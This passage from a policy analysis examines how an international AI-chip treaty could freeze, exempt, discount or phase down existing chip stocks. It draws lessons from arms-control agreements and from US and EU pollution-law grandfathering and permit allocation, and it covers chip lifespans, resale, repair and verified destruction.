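A freeze that counts only chips repeats the mistake of counting launchers. Capacity triples, and so does the gap between the two countries, even though both obey the treaty. The freeze would still slow growth, since A would take four years to reach 30 million instead of about 14 months. The table probably understates the growth the rule would allow, because chips will keep getting faster. Owners would also have a reason to replace chips sooner than usual, since that would be the only legal way to expand capacity.

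A freeze on capacity closes most of this gap. A could replace three H100s with one new chip, save electricity and stay at 10 million H100-equivalents. But it could still gain from anything that measure leaves out, such as more memory.

Requiring replacement chips to be the same model as the originals comes closest to Forsberg's proposal. Her supporters noted that the US Air Force expected to fly bombers built around 1960 into the 1990s, and that factories could resume making spare parts. But chipmakers move on to new models every year or two, and someone would have to pay them to keep an old production line open.

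Replacing failed chips also weakens the argument that a complete freeze is easy to verify. If no factory could make AI chips, any new chip would be evidence of cheating. But if 5 percent of the two countries' 11 million chips failed each year, factories would have to make 550,000 replacements a year. Inspectors would then have to check that factories stayed within a quota, which is what Forsberg's supporters had hoped to avoid.

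The treaty should also set a deadline for destroying each replaced chip. Under the Interim Agreement, a country had to begin dismantling old launchers by the time the replacement submarine started its sea trials. If A replaces 2.5 million chips a year and keeps each old one running for three months after its replacement arrives, it will have about 625,000 extra chips at any time, more than half of B's stock. Requiring certified destruction of the old chips before the new ones are switched on would prevent this, but some computing time would be lost.

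None of these rules would limit improvements in software. A frozen stock of chips would become more useful as developers learned to do more with it, and the country with better developers would gain most. Critics of the nuclear freeze similarly feared that American bombers would become less useful as Soviet air defences improved, because Forsberg's proposal didn't limit those defences.

### When the side that is behind might accept

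The United States accepted fewer launchers in 1972 because it expected to fall further behind without a deal, and because it led in warheads and bombers, which the agreement didn't limit. B might likewise accept a freeze to avoid falling further behind. If both stocks keep growing 2.6-fold a year, the gap between them will rise from 9 million to 61 million in two years, whereas a freeze on capacity would hold it at 9 million.

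The calculation changes if B is catching up. If B's stock grows fourfold a year and A's grows 2.6-fold, B will match A in about five years and four months. A freeze would prevent that, so B would want something in return.

The freeze could use a unit that favours B. Suppose B's 1 million H100-equivalents consist of 4 million weak chips. Under a freeze on the number of chips, B could replace them all with chips three times as fast as an H100 and reach 12 million H100-equivalents, while A went from 10 million to 30 million. A's lead would shrink from 10:1 to 2.5:1, so A would presumably insist on freezing capacity instead.

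Negotiators could also let B's stock grow a little. If A stayed at 10 million and B could rise to 2 million, B's stock would double but the combined total would increase by only 9 percent. A could defend this at home more easily if B were allowed to grow only after good inspection results.

An end date would help too, because under a permanent freeze B, or in reality China, would have to accept second place indefinitely. Five years would be a long time for chips, since a stock growing 2.6-fold a year would otherwise multiply almost 120-fold. B would give up much less under a term of one or two years. But the end date would not necessarily give B bargaining power, because if both countries resumed their old growth, A would add 16 million H100-equivalents in the first year and B only 1.6 million. In 1972, Kissinger's office expected the end date to help the United States because new American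 submarines and bombers would be nearly ready by then. B could prepare similarly by building power stations and chip factories during the freeze, unless A had insisted on freezing those as well.

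## How pollution law has treated existing sources

A freeze would require every holder to stop adding chips, whereas pollution law has usually been easier on existing sources than on new ones, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. They use "grandfathering" for two arrangements. The US Clean Air Act exempts old power plants from standards that new ones must meet. Emissions trading systems give existing companies free permits to pollute, based on what they emitted or burned in the past. An old plant loses its exemption when it closes, which gives its owner a reason to keep it running. That reason is much weaker under free permits, because the company may be able to close the plant and sell the permits.

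### The Clean Air Act's exemption for old plants

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large new coal boilers could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, per million British thermal units of heat. Companies could meet this standard by burning low-sulfur coal. After Congress tightened the law in 1977, new boilers also had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released. In practice, this required a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run, according to government estimates cited in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

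The 1977 law also created New Source Review, which required a company to get a permit before building a large source of pollution or making a major modification to an existing one. Existing plants without major modifications had to meet only state rules, which were generally weaker.

Congress expected this exemption to fade away as old plants closed, which people at the time thought would happen after about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years, according to Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke's 2016 book *Struggling for Air*. But Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. That alone doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open, because Congress may have underestimated how long a boiler can last.

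There is good reason to think it helped, though. Suppose an old plant costs $60 million a year to run, and the cost rises by $2 million a year as the plant wears out. A new plant would cost $70 million a year, including construction, so the owner replaces the old plant after five years, when the costs are equal. If only new plants need a scrubber, which adds $10 million a year, the owner waits ten years. If the old plant needs one too, at $12 million a year because it is harder to fit, the owner replaces the plant after four years.

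The exemption can raise pollution for a while. If an old plant emits 50,000 tons a year and a new one without a scrubber emits 20,000, an owner who replaces the old plant after five years emits 350,000 tons over ten years. If a standard for new plants only leads the owner to keep the old plant for all ten years, the total is 500,000 tons. A new plant with a scrubber might then emit just 3,000 tons a year, 17,000 fewer than one without, but it would take almost nine years to offset the extra 150,000 tons.

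*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) sets out the general version of this argument. The harm is greatest when equipment lasts a long time, when new models are much cleaner than old ones, and when old equipment gets dirtier with age. Companies may also run their old plants more. Running a scrubber costs money, so a utility with one scrubbed plant and one exempt plant can save money by using the exempt one first. Stavins cites a 1993 study that found utilities doing this.

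Strict standards for new plants can also be a poor use of money. Some factories could replace a boiler with a gas turbine that supplies both heat and electricity and is already fairly clean. Requiring more pollution controls on the turbine cost over $25,000 per ton removed, by one estimate that Stavins cites. That was 25 to 75 times the cost of removing a ton from existing sources.

### What happened to cars and power plants

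The economist Howard Gruenspecht studied the stricter US emissions standards of 1981, which applied only to new cars. He estimated that higher prices reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years, which kept older cars on the road. As a result, he calculated, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, according to Stavins, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent lower, so the increase in emissions from cars was small and temporary.

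Power plants last much longer, and the evidence on their emissions is more mixed. One study covering 1969 to 1983 found that regulation had raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent, but it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins's suggested explanation is that coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so the older ones may not have been dirtier. But another study of the period concluded that delayed retirements had harmed the environment.

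The most recent estimates are larger. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, compared exempt coal boilers with those subject to New Source Review, accounting for each state's sulfur rules. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. At those rates, 72 percent of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the others. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

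The resulting damage is harder to estimate. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the additional sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, whereas their 2022 draft had put it at up to $65 billion for 1998. Their findings on retirement changed much less. Revesz, who co-wrote the study, is a long-standing critic of the exemption.

*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) models how owners decide whether to scrap a boiler, add a scrubber or change fuel. The model was fitted to data on about 1,800 boilers from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87 percent were exempt from the federal standards for new sources. When Heutel ended the exemption in the model, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and after ten years emissions were about 60 percent lower than with the exemption. The model treats each boiler separately, so it probably overstates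 how quickly a whole industry could rebuild. Much of the emissions reduction comes simply from applying the standard to far more boilers.

Heutel also tested a 10 percent tightening of the standards that left the exemption in place. Owners of exempt boilers scrapped fewer of them, as the theory predicts, but total emissions still fell by 10 percent over ten years. Most of the new boilers that owners decided not to build would have burned coal, so delaying them did less harm than delaying clean boilers would have. His results count against the exemption but don't support the stronger claim that strict standards for new plants made pollution worse.

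Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that generating units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. Owners in those counties should have been the most reluctant to close old plants, because new ones faced the strictest rules there. The exemption for old plants seemed to matter only where much of the rest of the state also had bad air, so that a replacement would face strict rules almost anywhere nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram called this evidence intriguing but not conclusive.

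### When a repair counts as a new plant

New Source Review also covers major modifications, because otherwise an owner could replace an exempt plant piece by piece and keep the exemption forever. Routine maintenance doesn't count as a major modification, and companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have argued about the difference almost since the programme began.

The leading case involved Wisconsin Electric, which planned to overhaul several old coal units. In 1988 the EPA decided that the work wasn't routine and would extend the units' lives, so New Source Review applied. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 that the work wasn't routine, but rejected part of the agency's method for predicting the plant's future emissions.

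The ruling didn't settle which work on an existing plant would require modern pollution controls. In November 1999 the government took action against seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted them to install modern controls or shut the plants. The companies said they had only replaced worn parts, such as steam tubes and turbine blades, and that the government had changed its interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000) questioned whether the government's action would reduce emissions or just lead to expensive litigation.

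The rule could also discourage useful upgrades. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a better design that would save fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed not to run the plant harder than before. The utilities claimed that such rulings were making the whole industry less efficient.

Bushnell and Wolfram tested that claim, and their results suggest the industry exaggerated. A plant that already had a scrubber had little to lose if the government treated it as new, so they compared such plants with those that had none. From 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was strictest, the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the others, though several other versions of the calculation showed no clear effect. Their fuel efficiency didn't get measurably worse, and the data ruled out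 a loss of even 1 percent. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), also found less investment but no discernible effect on emissions.

In 2003 the Bush administration issued a rule to settle which equipment replacements counted as routine and were therefore exempt. Work would qualify if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year, so an owner could have spent the price of an entire plant in five years without losing the exemption. The change made it harder to enforce the law against coal-fired utilities, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce Against Coal-fired* (2004). A court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

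The exemption lasted far longer than Congress intended. In 2004, units with no controls for either sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides still made up 45 percent of the capacity of large coal-fired units, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006).

### Free permits for acid rain pollution

In 1990 Congress added a trading system for sulfur dioxide. The government issued a fixed number of permits each year, and a power company had to give up one permit for each ton it emitted. It could buy more permits or sell those it didn't need. The system covered large, dirty plants from 1995 and most others from 2000.

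Existing plants got most of the permits free. The basic formula was:

free permits = permitted emission rate × average yearly fuel use in 1985–1987

The permitted rate was 2.5 pounds per MMBtu in the first phase and, for most plants, no more than 1.2 in the second. The government then adjusted the results to fit the national total. A plant that had burned an average of 20 million MMBtu a year would start with permits for 50 million pounds, or 25,000 tons, in the first phase. At the 1.2-pound rate, it would start with permits for 12,000 tons.

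The formula used years that had ended before the law passed, so nobody could get more permits by burning more coal. At least in the first phase, a dirty plant got no more permits than a clean one that burned the same amount of fuel. Owners also kept their permits after closing a plant, as Bialek and colleagues note, so the permits gave them no reason to keep it open. A new plant got no permits under the formula and had to buy what it needed.

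That need not change who cuts pollution, though it looks unfair to newcomers. Suppose the plant emits 40,000 tons a year and could halve that for $200 a ton, or $4 million, while permits cost $300 each. The table shows the plant's yearly costs with different numbers of free permits, after it buys or sells any permits.

| Free permits | Cost if it cuts emissions | Cost if it doesn't | Saving from the cut |
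|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |
| 12,000 | $6.4 million | $8.4 million | $2 million |
| None | $10 million | $12 million | $2 million |

The owner is much richer with 25,000 free permits than with none, but cutting emissions saves it $2 million either way. Every ton it emits uses a permit it could have sold for $300. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins called this the independence property in a 2011 article, because the final pattern of pollution is independent of who got the permits at the start.

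The result holds only if the number of free permits a company receives does not depend on what it does from now on. Trading must also be cheap and easy, or a company may just use the permits it was given. No company can be big enough to move the permit price. Companies must also try to minimise their costs and be free to keep what they save. A regulated utility that has to pass its profits from selling permits to customers, but can charge them for a scrubber, may build the scrubber even when buying permits would be cheaper. Price uncertainty can also matter if companies hold spare permits in case they need them.

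Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, tested whether European power producers changed their carbon dioxide emissions when they lost free permits. Producers overall, and the larger ones in particular, bought more permits instead of changing their emissions. Small producers may have behaved differently, perhaps because trading cost them too much, but the evidence for that is weaker and they account for a small share of emissions.

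Under an exemption, an old plant that cuts its emissions by a ton has nothing to sell, and a new plant can't pay an old one to cut pollution instead of cutting its own.

### Europe's first attempt, 2005–2007

The European Union began trading carbon dioxide permits in 2005, with a three-year trial phase covering power stations and heavy industry. Each government decided how many permits its companies would get, subject to approval by the European Commission, and had to give away at least 95 percent of them.

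Most governments had no reliable emissions records for individual plants, so they had to ask companies for past figures at short notice. A company that reported high emissions could expect more permits. Governments also relied on companies' growth forecasts, and none wanted to be stricter with its own industry than its neighbours were.

The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions in 2005 had been about 4 percent lower than the number of permits. The permit price more than halved within weeks, from around €30 a tonne. Companies couldn't save these permits for the next phase, so by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless. Some of the surplus may have been real cuts in pollution, since companies had expected permits to stay expensive, but without good records from before 2005, nobody could say exactly how much. Europe's surplus came largely from not knowing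 what the baseline was, unlike Kyoto's, which came from an economic collapse after the base year.

Power companies still made large profits. Suppose a coal plant emits 1 tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit to emit 1 tonne sells for €20. Generating a megawatt-hour uses up a permit the company could have sold, so the company wants €20 more for the electricity, even though the permit was free. If the market price rises by the full €20, the company earns an extra €20 million on 1 million megawatt-hours with no increase in its costs. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands were passing on 60 to 100 percent of the permits' value.

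Selling the permits would also have raised electricity prices, but governments would have received the money. Manufacturers that competed with companies outside Europe were less able to raise their prices, so the case for giving them free permits was stronger.

### Permits for plants that open or close

European governments also reserved free permits for new plants. This made the system look fairer to newcomers, but it subsidized construction, and some governments gave more permits to dirtier designs. Under Germany's rules, a new coal plant could get about twice as many permits per unit of electricity as an efficient gas plant. A company choosing between them would have had less reason to pick gas than if it had to buy all its permits.

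Most governments took permits away when a plant closed. Suppose an old plant loses €5 million a year, counting the permits it uses at their market price, and gets free permits worth €8 million. An owner who can keep the permits after closing the plant will close it and save €5 million, but one who would lose them is €3 million better off keeping it open. Much the same incentive kept America's exempt boilers running. Germany weakened this incentive by letting owners transfer permits from a closed plant to its replacement.

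Governments had an understandable reason for the closure rule: few politicians want to explain why a company that shut a factory and laid off its workers still gets free permits. The lawmakers who designed the acid rain programme accepted that criticism and let companies keep receiving permits for closed plants, so companies had no reason to keep a plant open just for its permits.

### Baselines that keep moving

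A baseline fixed in 1985–1987 looks more and more out of date as companies grow and shrink, so there is always pressure to update it. But updating it lets companies earn a bigger allocation by producing more now.

If a power plant gets half a free permit next period for each megawatt-hour it generates in this one, and permits are worth €20, each megawatt-hour earns a €10 bonus. A company that spends €45 to generate a megawatt-hour and sells it for €40 would normally stop generating, but the bonus turns its €5 loss into a €5 gain. For the same reason, Chinese refrigerant makers sold at a loss before their quotas were set.

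Basing updates to free permits on emissions is worse than basing them on output. If every tonne a company emits today brings it 0.8 of a free permit later, emitting a tonne costs it only €4 when permits cost €20, and it loses money on any cut that costs more than €4 a tonne. The company would also have reason to delay cuts it had already planned. This could happen even if no rule promised an update, because companies can guess that one is coming. When the EU set its limits for 2008–2012, it relied heavily on emissions from 2005, when trading had already begun, so a company that had cut early could reasonably have felt cheated.

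Updating gives growing companies more permits, and by rewarding production it may stop a factory from moving to a country with no limit. But it also leads some companies to produce more than they otherwise would.

### Why legislators keep doing it

Grandfathering helps pollution laws win votes. Exempting old plants can "buy the support of existing sources", or at least weaken their opposition, Revesz said at a meeting reported by Harvey (2016). Owners of old plants know what a new rule would cost them, while the people who will build plants in 20 years have no lobby yet. In the 1960s, California's car owners blocked a requirement to fit pollution controls to old cars. Stavins adds that existing companies like strict rules for new plants because those rules keep competitors out.

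Applying new standards to existing plants also raises a question of fairness. Somebody who built a legal plant in 1965 couldn't have known about a standard from 1977, and adding a scrubber later usually costs more than including it in the design. That is a good argument for giving owners time or money, but a much weaker one for an exemption with no end date, since by 1995 a plant built in 1965 had already run for the 30 years that Congress expected.

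An end date could fix this if legislators stuck to it. The Cato Institute argues that legislators will be tempted to extend the exemption in return for political support, and that experience suggests the temptation is strong. Pressure to loosen the rules for modified and new plants also continues. The Trump administration has proposed weakening New Source Review and named power for AI data centres among the beneficiaries, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Changes to New Source Review Program Would Mean Higher Costs, Health Risks*.

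Free permits can win the same votes as exemptions with less pollution. Under a fixed total, a senator who wins 10,000 more permits for plants at home takes them from plants elsewhere, so the country's emissions stay the same, whereas exempting those plants would increase emissions.

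## Exempting, discounting or phasing down legacy chips

A treaty doesn't have to exempt old chips completely, as the Clean Air Act exempted old power plants, or count them all in full. It can also count each legacy chip as a fraction of a new one. One formula covers all of these options:

discount factor × legacy chips + new chips ≤ cap

Suppose the cap is 6 million H100-equivalents for each country, slightly higher than the 5 million in earlier examples. With a discount factor of one half, A's 10 million legacy chips use up 5 million of its cap, so it can add 1 million new ones and hold 11 million in all. B's 1 million legacy chips use up half a million, so it can hold 6.5 million. The table shows the most that each country could hold, in millions:

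| Discount factor | A | B | Gap | A must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exempt) | 16 | 7 | 9 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 11 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Nothing |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 (counted in full) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

A factor of 0.6 is the highest that lets A keep all its chips. If A's main demand is that nobody has to give up a working chip, negotiators could offer 0.6 instead of a full exemption. The two countries' combined maximum would then be 16.4 million rather than 23 million.

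START counted some weapons at a discount. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, no matter how many bombs it could carry.

A phase-down reaches the final cap more slowly. If A's limit falls by 1 million a year, it goes from 10 million to 6 million in four years. For A, this has the same effect as raising the discount factor each year, from 0.6 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.86 and then 1. If B's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, B could reach 6 million in a little under two years, when A could still hold about 8 million.

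### How quickly old chips leave service

Some of the reduction could happen without anyone removing a working chip. If 10 percent of A's legacy chips leave service each year and A doesn't replace them, its stock falls from 10 million to 6.6 million after four years and reaches 6 million late in the fifth year. A would then have to remove only about 600,000 working chips under a four-year phase-down, and none under a five-year one.

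Real chips seem to fail much less often than that. The 9 percent annual failure rate that SpaceDaily cites from a Meta study counts interruptions to a training job, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). Owners can fix many of these by restarting the job. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, according to *Leto* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes another large training job with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each had meant a dead server, the owner would have lost most of its servers within a year or so.

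For actual replacements, Zeoli uses data from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced six chips in all, or 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. The H100s were also new and lightly used, and harder use might wear chips out faster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports average utilisation of about 20 percent for the H100s, compared with 51 percent for the A100s.

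Owners usually retire chips for reasons other than failure. Google Cloud stopped renting out its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli reports that neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. Goedecke reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) says that chips at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do five or six years of intensive work and then several more years of lighter work.

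Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a much shorter life of one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Zeoli traces the architect's claim to a single 2024 post and notes that Alphabet's head of infrastructure later said seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilisation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how investors and technology companies are still arguing about whether five or six years is a realistic life for accounting purposes. The evidence for long lives is better, although much of it comes from companies that want their chips to look durable.

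The retirement age matters a great deal because A's stock is so young. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, only about 2 percent of it would be more than four years old on the cutoff date. Old chips would therefore leave slowly at first and then almost all at once:

| Assumption | A's legacy chips after four years, in millions | Time to fall to 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent leave each year | 6.6 | 4.8 years |
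| 3 percent leave each year | 8.9 | 17 years |
| 0.82 percent leave each year | 9.7 | 62 years |
| Owners retire every chip at age three | 0 | 2 years |
| Owners retire every chip at age six | 8.5 | 5 years |
| Owners retire every chip at age eight | 9.8 | 7 years |

If owners retire chips at six years old, then by the end of a four-year phase-down A would have removed 2.5 million chips that it would otherwise still be using. By the end of a five-year phase-down, that figure would be about 150,000. Negotiators should therefore find out how old each party's chips are before they agree on a schedule.

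A cap would probably also make owners keep chips longer. Cloud companies retired their P100s and V100s while they could buy as many new chips as they liked. Under a full exemption, retiring an old chip doesn't allow its owner to add a new one under the cap, so the owner would keep it as long as it earned more than it cost to run. Zeoli estimates that a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run.

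With a discount factor of one half, old chips count at half their capacity, so an owner has to retire two H100-equivalents of old chips to make room for one of new chips. Few would do so at recent prices. In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce* (Jeong, 2026). The B200 is a little more than twice as fast, so customers were paying about the same per unit of capacity for both. Even if old chips counted in full, the main reason to replace them would be to save electricity and space.

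### When an old chip changes hands

An exemption that lasts until a chip is retired needs a rule for sales. Suppose old chips are exempt and companies in A sell 2 million of them to companies in B. Without the sale, A could hold 16 million chips and B 7 million, for a total of 23 million.

If the exemption moves with the chips, A can hold 14 million and B 9 million, so the total stays at 23 million. If the exemption ends on sale, the chips count towards B's cap, so B can still hold only 7 million and the total falls to 21 million. The worst rule would let A keep its exemption and buy 2 million replacements while B also treated the old chips as exempt, which would raise the total to 25 million.

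Ending the exemption on sale gives the lowest total, but it discourages owners from selling chips to someone who would make better use of them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the exemption when a chip is sold within a country and end it when the chip crosses a border, which wouldn't raise any country's total. If the treaty limited companies as well as countries, it would also have to cover mergers, because a company could otherwise acquire exempt chips by buying the firm that owned them.

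The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that chip transfers between parties will be approved and transfers to anyone else refused. A stock limit would especially need the presumption of refusal, because otherwise a party could lower its total by sending old chips to a non-party and using them remotely.

### Repairs and replacements

Repairs would be frequent even if few chips died. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. Those rates probably include failures in parts other than the AI chips. If they applied to A's whole stock, 200,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would need attention every month, so inspectors couldn't approve each repair in advance.

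Power companies argued for decades about when a repair turned an old plant into a new one. The distinction should be easier to draw for chips, because each is a separate object, usually with a serial number. Drafters could define the exempt item as the processor and the memory packaged with it. An owner could then replace fans, cables or power supplies without losing the exemption, but a new processor would count as a new chip even if it went into an old server. Faster network links are harder to handle, because they could make a group of old chips much more useful for training without adding any H100-equivalents. A treaty that restricted training would therefore have to limit network links separately.

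Suppliers may replace a broken chip instead of repairing it. If every replacement inherits the exemption, the exempt stock never shrinks. At an annual failure rate of 0.82 percent, A would need about 82,000 replacements a year. Drafters could let a replacement inherit the exemption if the broken chip is still under warranty, the replacement is the same model, and inspectors see the broken chip destroyed. After the warranty ends, a replacement should count as a new chip.

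Owners would also have spares. Cui and colleagues calculated that a training job using 800 chips for a month could need 5 to 20 percent more chips to cover failures. Spares that A has on the cutoff date are legacy chips and belong in its baseline declaration. A could install them as others failed, which would maintain its number of working chips for years without new purchases.

### Proving that a chip has gone

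A chip that a data centre has retired may still be useful to someone else. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster entirely from second-hand parts, including 128 V100s, and ran it for a year. Its chips have 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total, about as much as 25 H100s. With custom software, it could run a language model with 70 billion parameters at a competitive speed. By March 2026, a copy of the cluster would have cost about $22,000.

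If A's companies retired 10 percent of their legacy chips each year and sold them instead of destroying them, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents would leave A's register in four years. That is more than three times B's initial stock, and many of those chips could still be running.

The draft treaty would count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until its technical body certifies their destruction. Owners could destroy chips only under oversight and with approved methods. They would also need permission to salvage or resell parts, since somebody could build a working chip or server from the remains of several broken ones.

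Under a stock limit, this rule would give owners a reason to have dead chips destroyed promptly, because each one would otherwise take up room under the cap. That incentive would be much weaker if legacy chips were exempt. A dead exempt chip takes up no room, so its owner could keep it and later move its serial number to a new chip. To prevent this, drafters could end the exemption for any chip that its owner can't start within, say, 90 days of an inspector asking to see it run.

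The work would be manageable. If A removed 1 million chips a year, inspectors would have to check and destroy about 2,700 a day, which they could do in batches at a few sites. Some owners might need payment before handing over working chips.

### What existing proposals do with old chips

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let countries keep their existing chips but restrict how they use them. Owners would have to move all but the smallest clusters into monitored sites. The technical body could limit the chips' speed, their numerical precision or the links between them. If inspectors couldn't verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off. The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production, set high enough to allow for replacing ageing chips and modest expansion for approved uses.

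Scher and colleagues present this as a compromise. If countries kept their chips, any that abandoned the treaty could quickly start building a dangerous AI system. Rebuilding might take a decade or more if they gave up both their chips and their chip factories, which would give others time to respond, but doing so would also end the safe uses of existing AI models.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies more on controlling new chips. A registry would cover both existing advanced chips and new ones, from the factory to their destruction. Only newly made chips would need built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Countries that didn't meet the agreement's safety standards would lose access to new chips but could keep their old ones.

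*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests finding existing chips through owners' reports and physical inspections, then monitoring them with cameras or other devices. It also discusses adding a secure processor to old chips.

All three proposals would track or monitor existing chips rather than count them at a fraction. A discount factor is useful only under a cap on holdings, whereas these proposals aim to control what countries do with chips or who can buy them. The blog proposal to limit only the data centres that the United States and China add comes closest to a discount, since it would in effect count existing data centres at zero.

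### Should old chips face stricter rules?

Exempting or discounting old chips loosens the rules for the chips that are hardest to check. New chips could contain hardware that confirms their location or reports on their use, but for old ones inspectors need to visit the site or fit an extra device. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old ones matter even if new ones soon outnumber them.

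A treaty could be lenient about how many old chips a country keeps but strict about how it uses them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

Drafters could also raise the discount factor above 1 for chips without built-in checks. At a factor of 1.25, A could keep only 4.8 million such chips under a cap of 6 million, but it could keep 6 million if it fitted them all with an approved device. The higher factor would have to wait until that device existed. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, while Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms to take two to five years to develop and another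 one or two to fit to old chips.

One could argue, though, that old chips lose value too quickly to justify the trouble. Belfield says that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. SpaceDaily reports an estimate by the analyst Gil Luria that a chip keeps only 10 to 15 percent of its value after three or four years. If so, 4 million H100-equivalents that cost $68 billion to $100 billion would be worth only $7 billion to $15 billion by the end of a four-year phase-down. Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026, second-hand prices had fallen 84 percent for the A100, released about six years earlier, and 99 percent for the V100, released about eight years earlier.

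But a cheap chip may still be capable. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. Old chips are cheap mainly because buyers can get better ones, and a cap would make better ones scarce. Rental prices already respond to shortages. One-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March as demand outran supply. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a sudden surplus had pushed rents down again.

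Very old chips' high electricity use is a better reason to worry less about them. Cao and colleagues estimate that, on an average power grid, second-hand systems can cause more than 40 times the carbon emissions of current systems for the same output from a 70-billion-parameter model. A secret cluster of V100s would need far more power than a modern cluster doing the same work, which would make it easier to find. This doesn't yet apply to most of A's stock, which is less than a year old on the cutoff date.

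### The options compared

The totals are the most that each country could hold, in millions of H100-equivalents, with a cap of 6 million.

| Option | Totals for A and B | Burden on holders | Ease of checking | Incentive to keep old chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt each chip until it is retired | 16 and 7, falling towards 6 each | None at first | Hard, because inspectors must tell old chips from new | Very strong, because retiring one makes no room for another |
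| Give owners a lasting allowance | 16 and 7 for as long as the treaty lasts | None | Easier, once the baseline is settled | Weak, because owners can replace old chips |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 11 and 6.5, falling towards 6 each | A can add only 1 million | Hard, for the same reason as an exemption | Strong, because retiring two makes room for one |
| Phase-down over four years | A falls from 10 to 6, B can rise to 6 | A loses 4 million, partly through normal retirement | Simple totals, but inspectors must certify each removal | Weak overall, but owners will wait for each deadline |
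| Count in full at once | 6 and 6 | A removes 4 million immediately | Simplest total, but a great deal to destroy at once | Weak, because retiring one makes room for one |
| Count in full, with a factor of 1.25 for chips without built-in checks | 4.8 and 5.75 if no old chip has the device, 6 and 6 if all do | A also pays for devices or removes more chips | Hard at first, easier as owners fit devices | Weakest, because retiring four makes room for five |

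## Recognised holders under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

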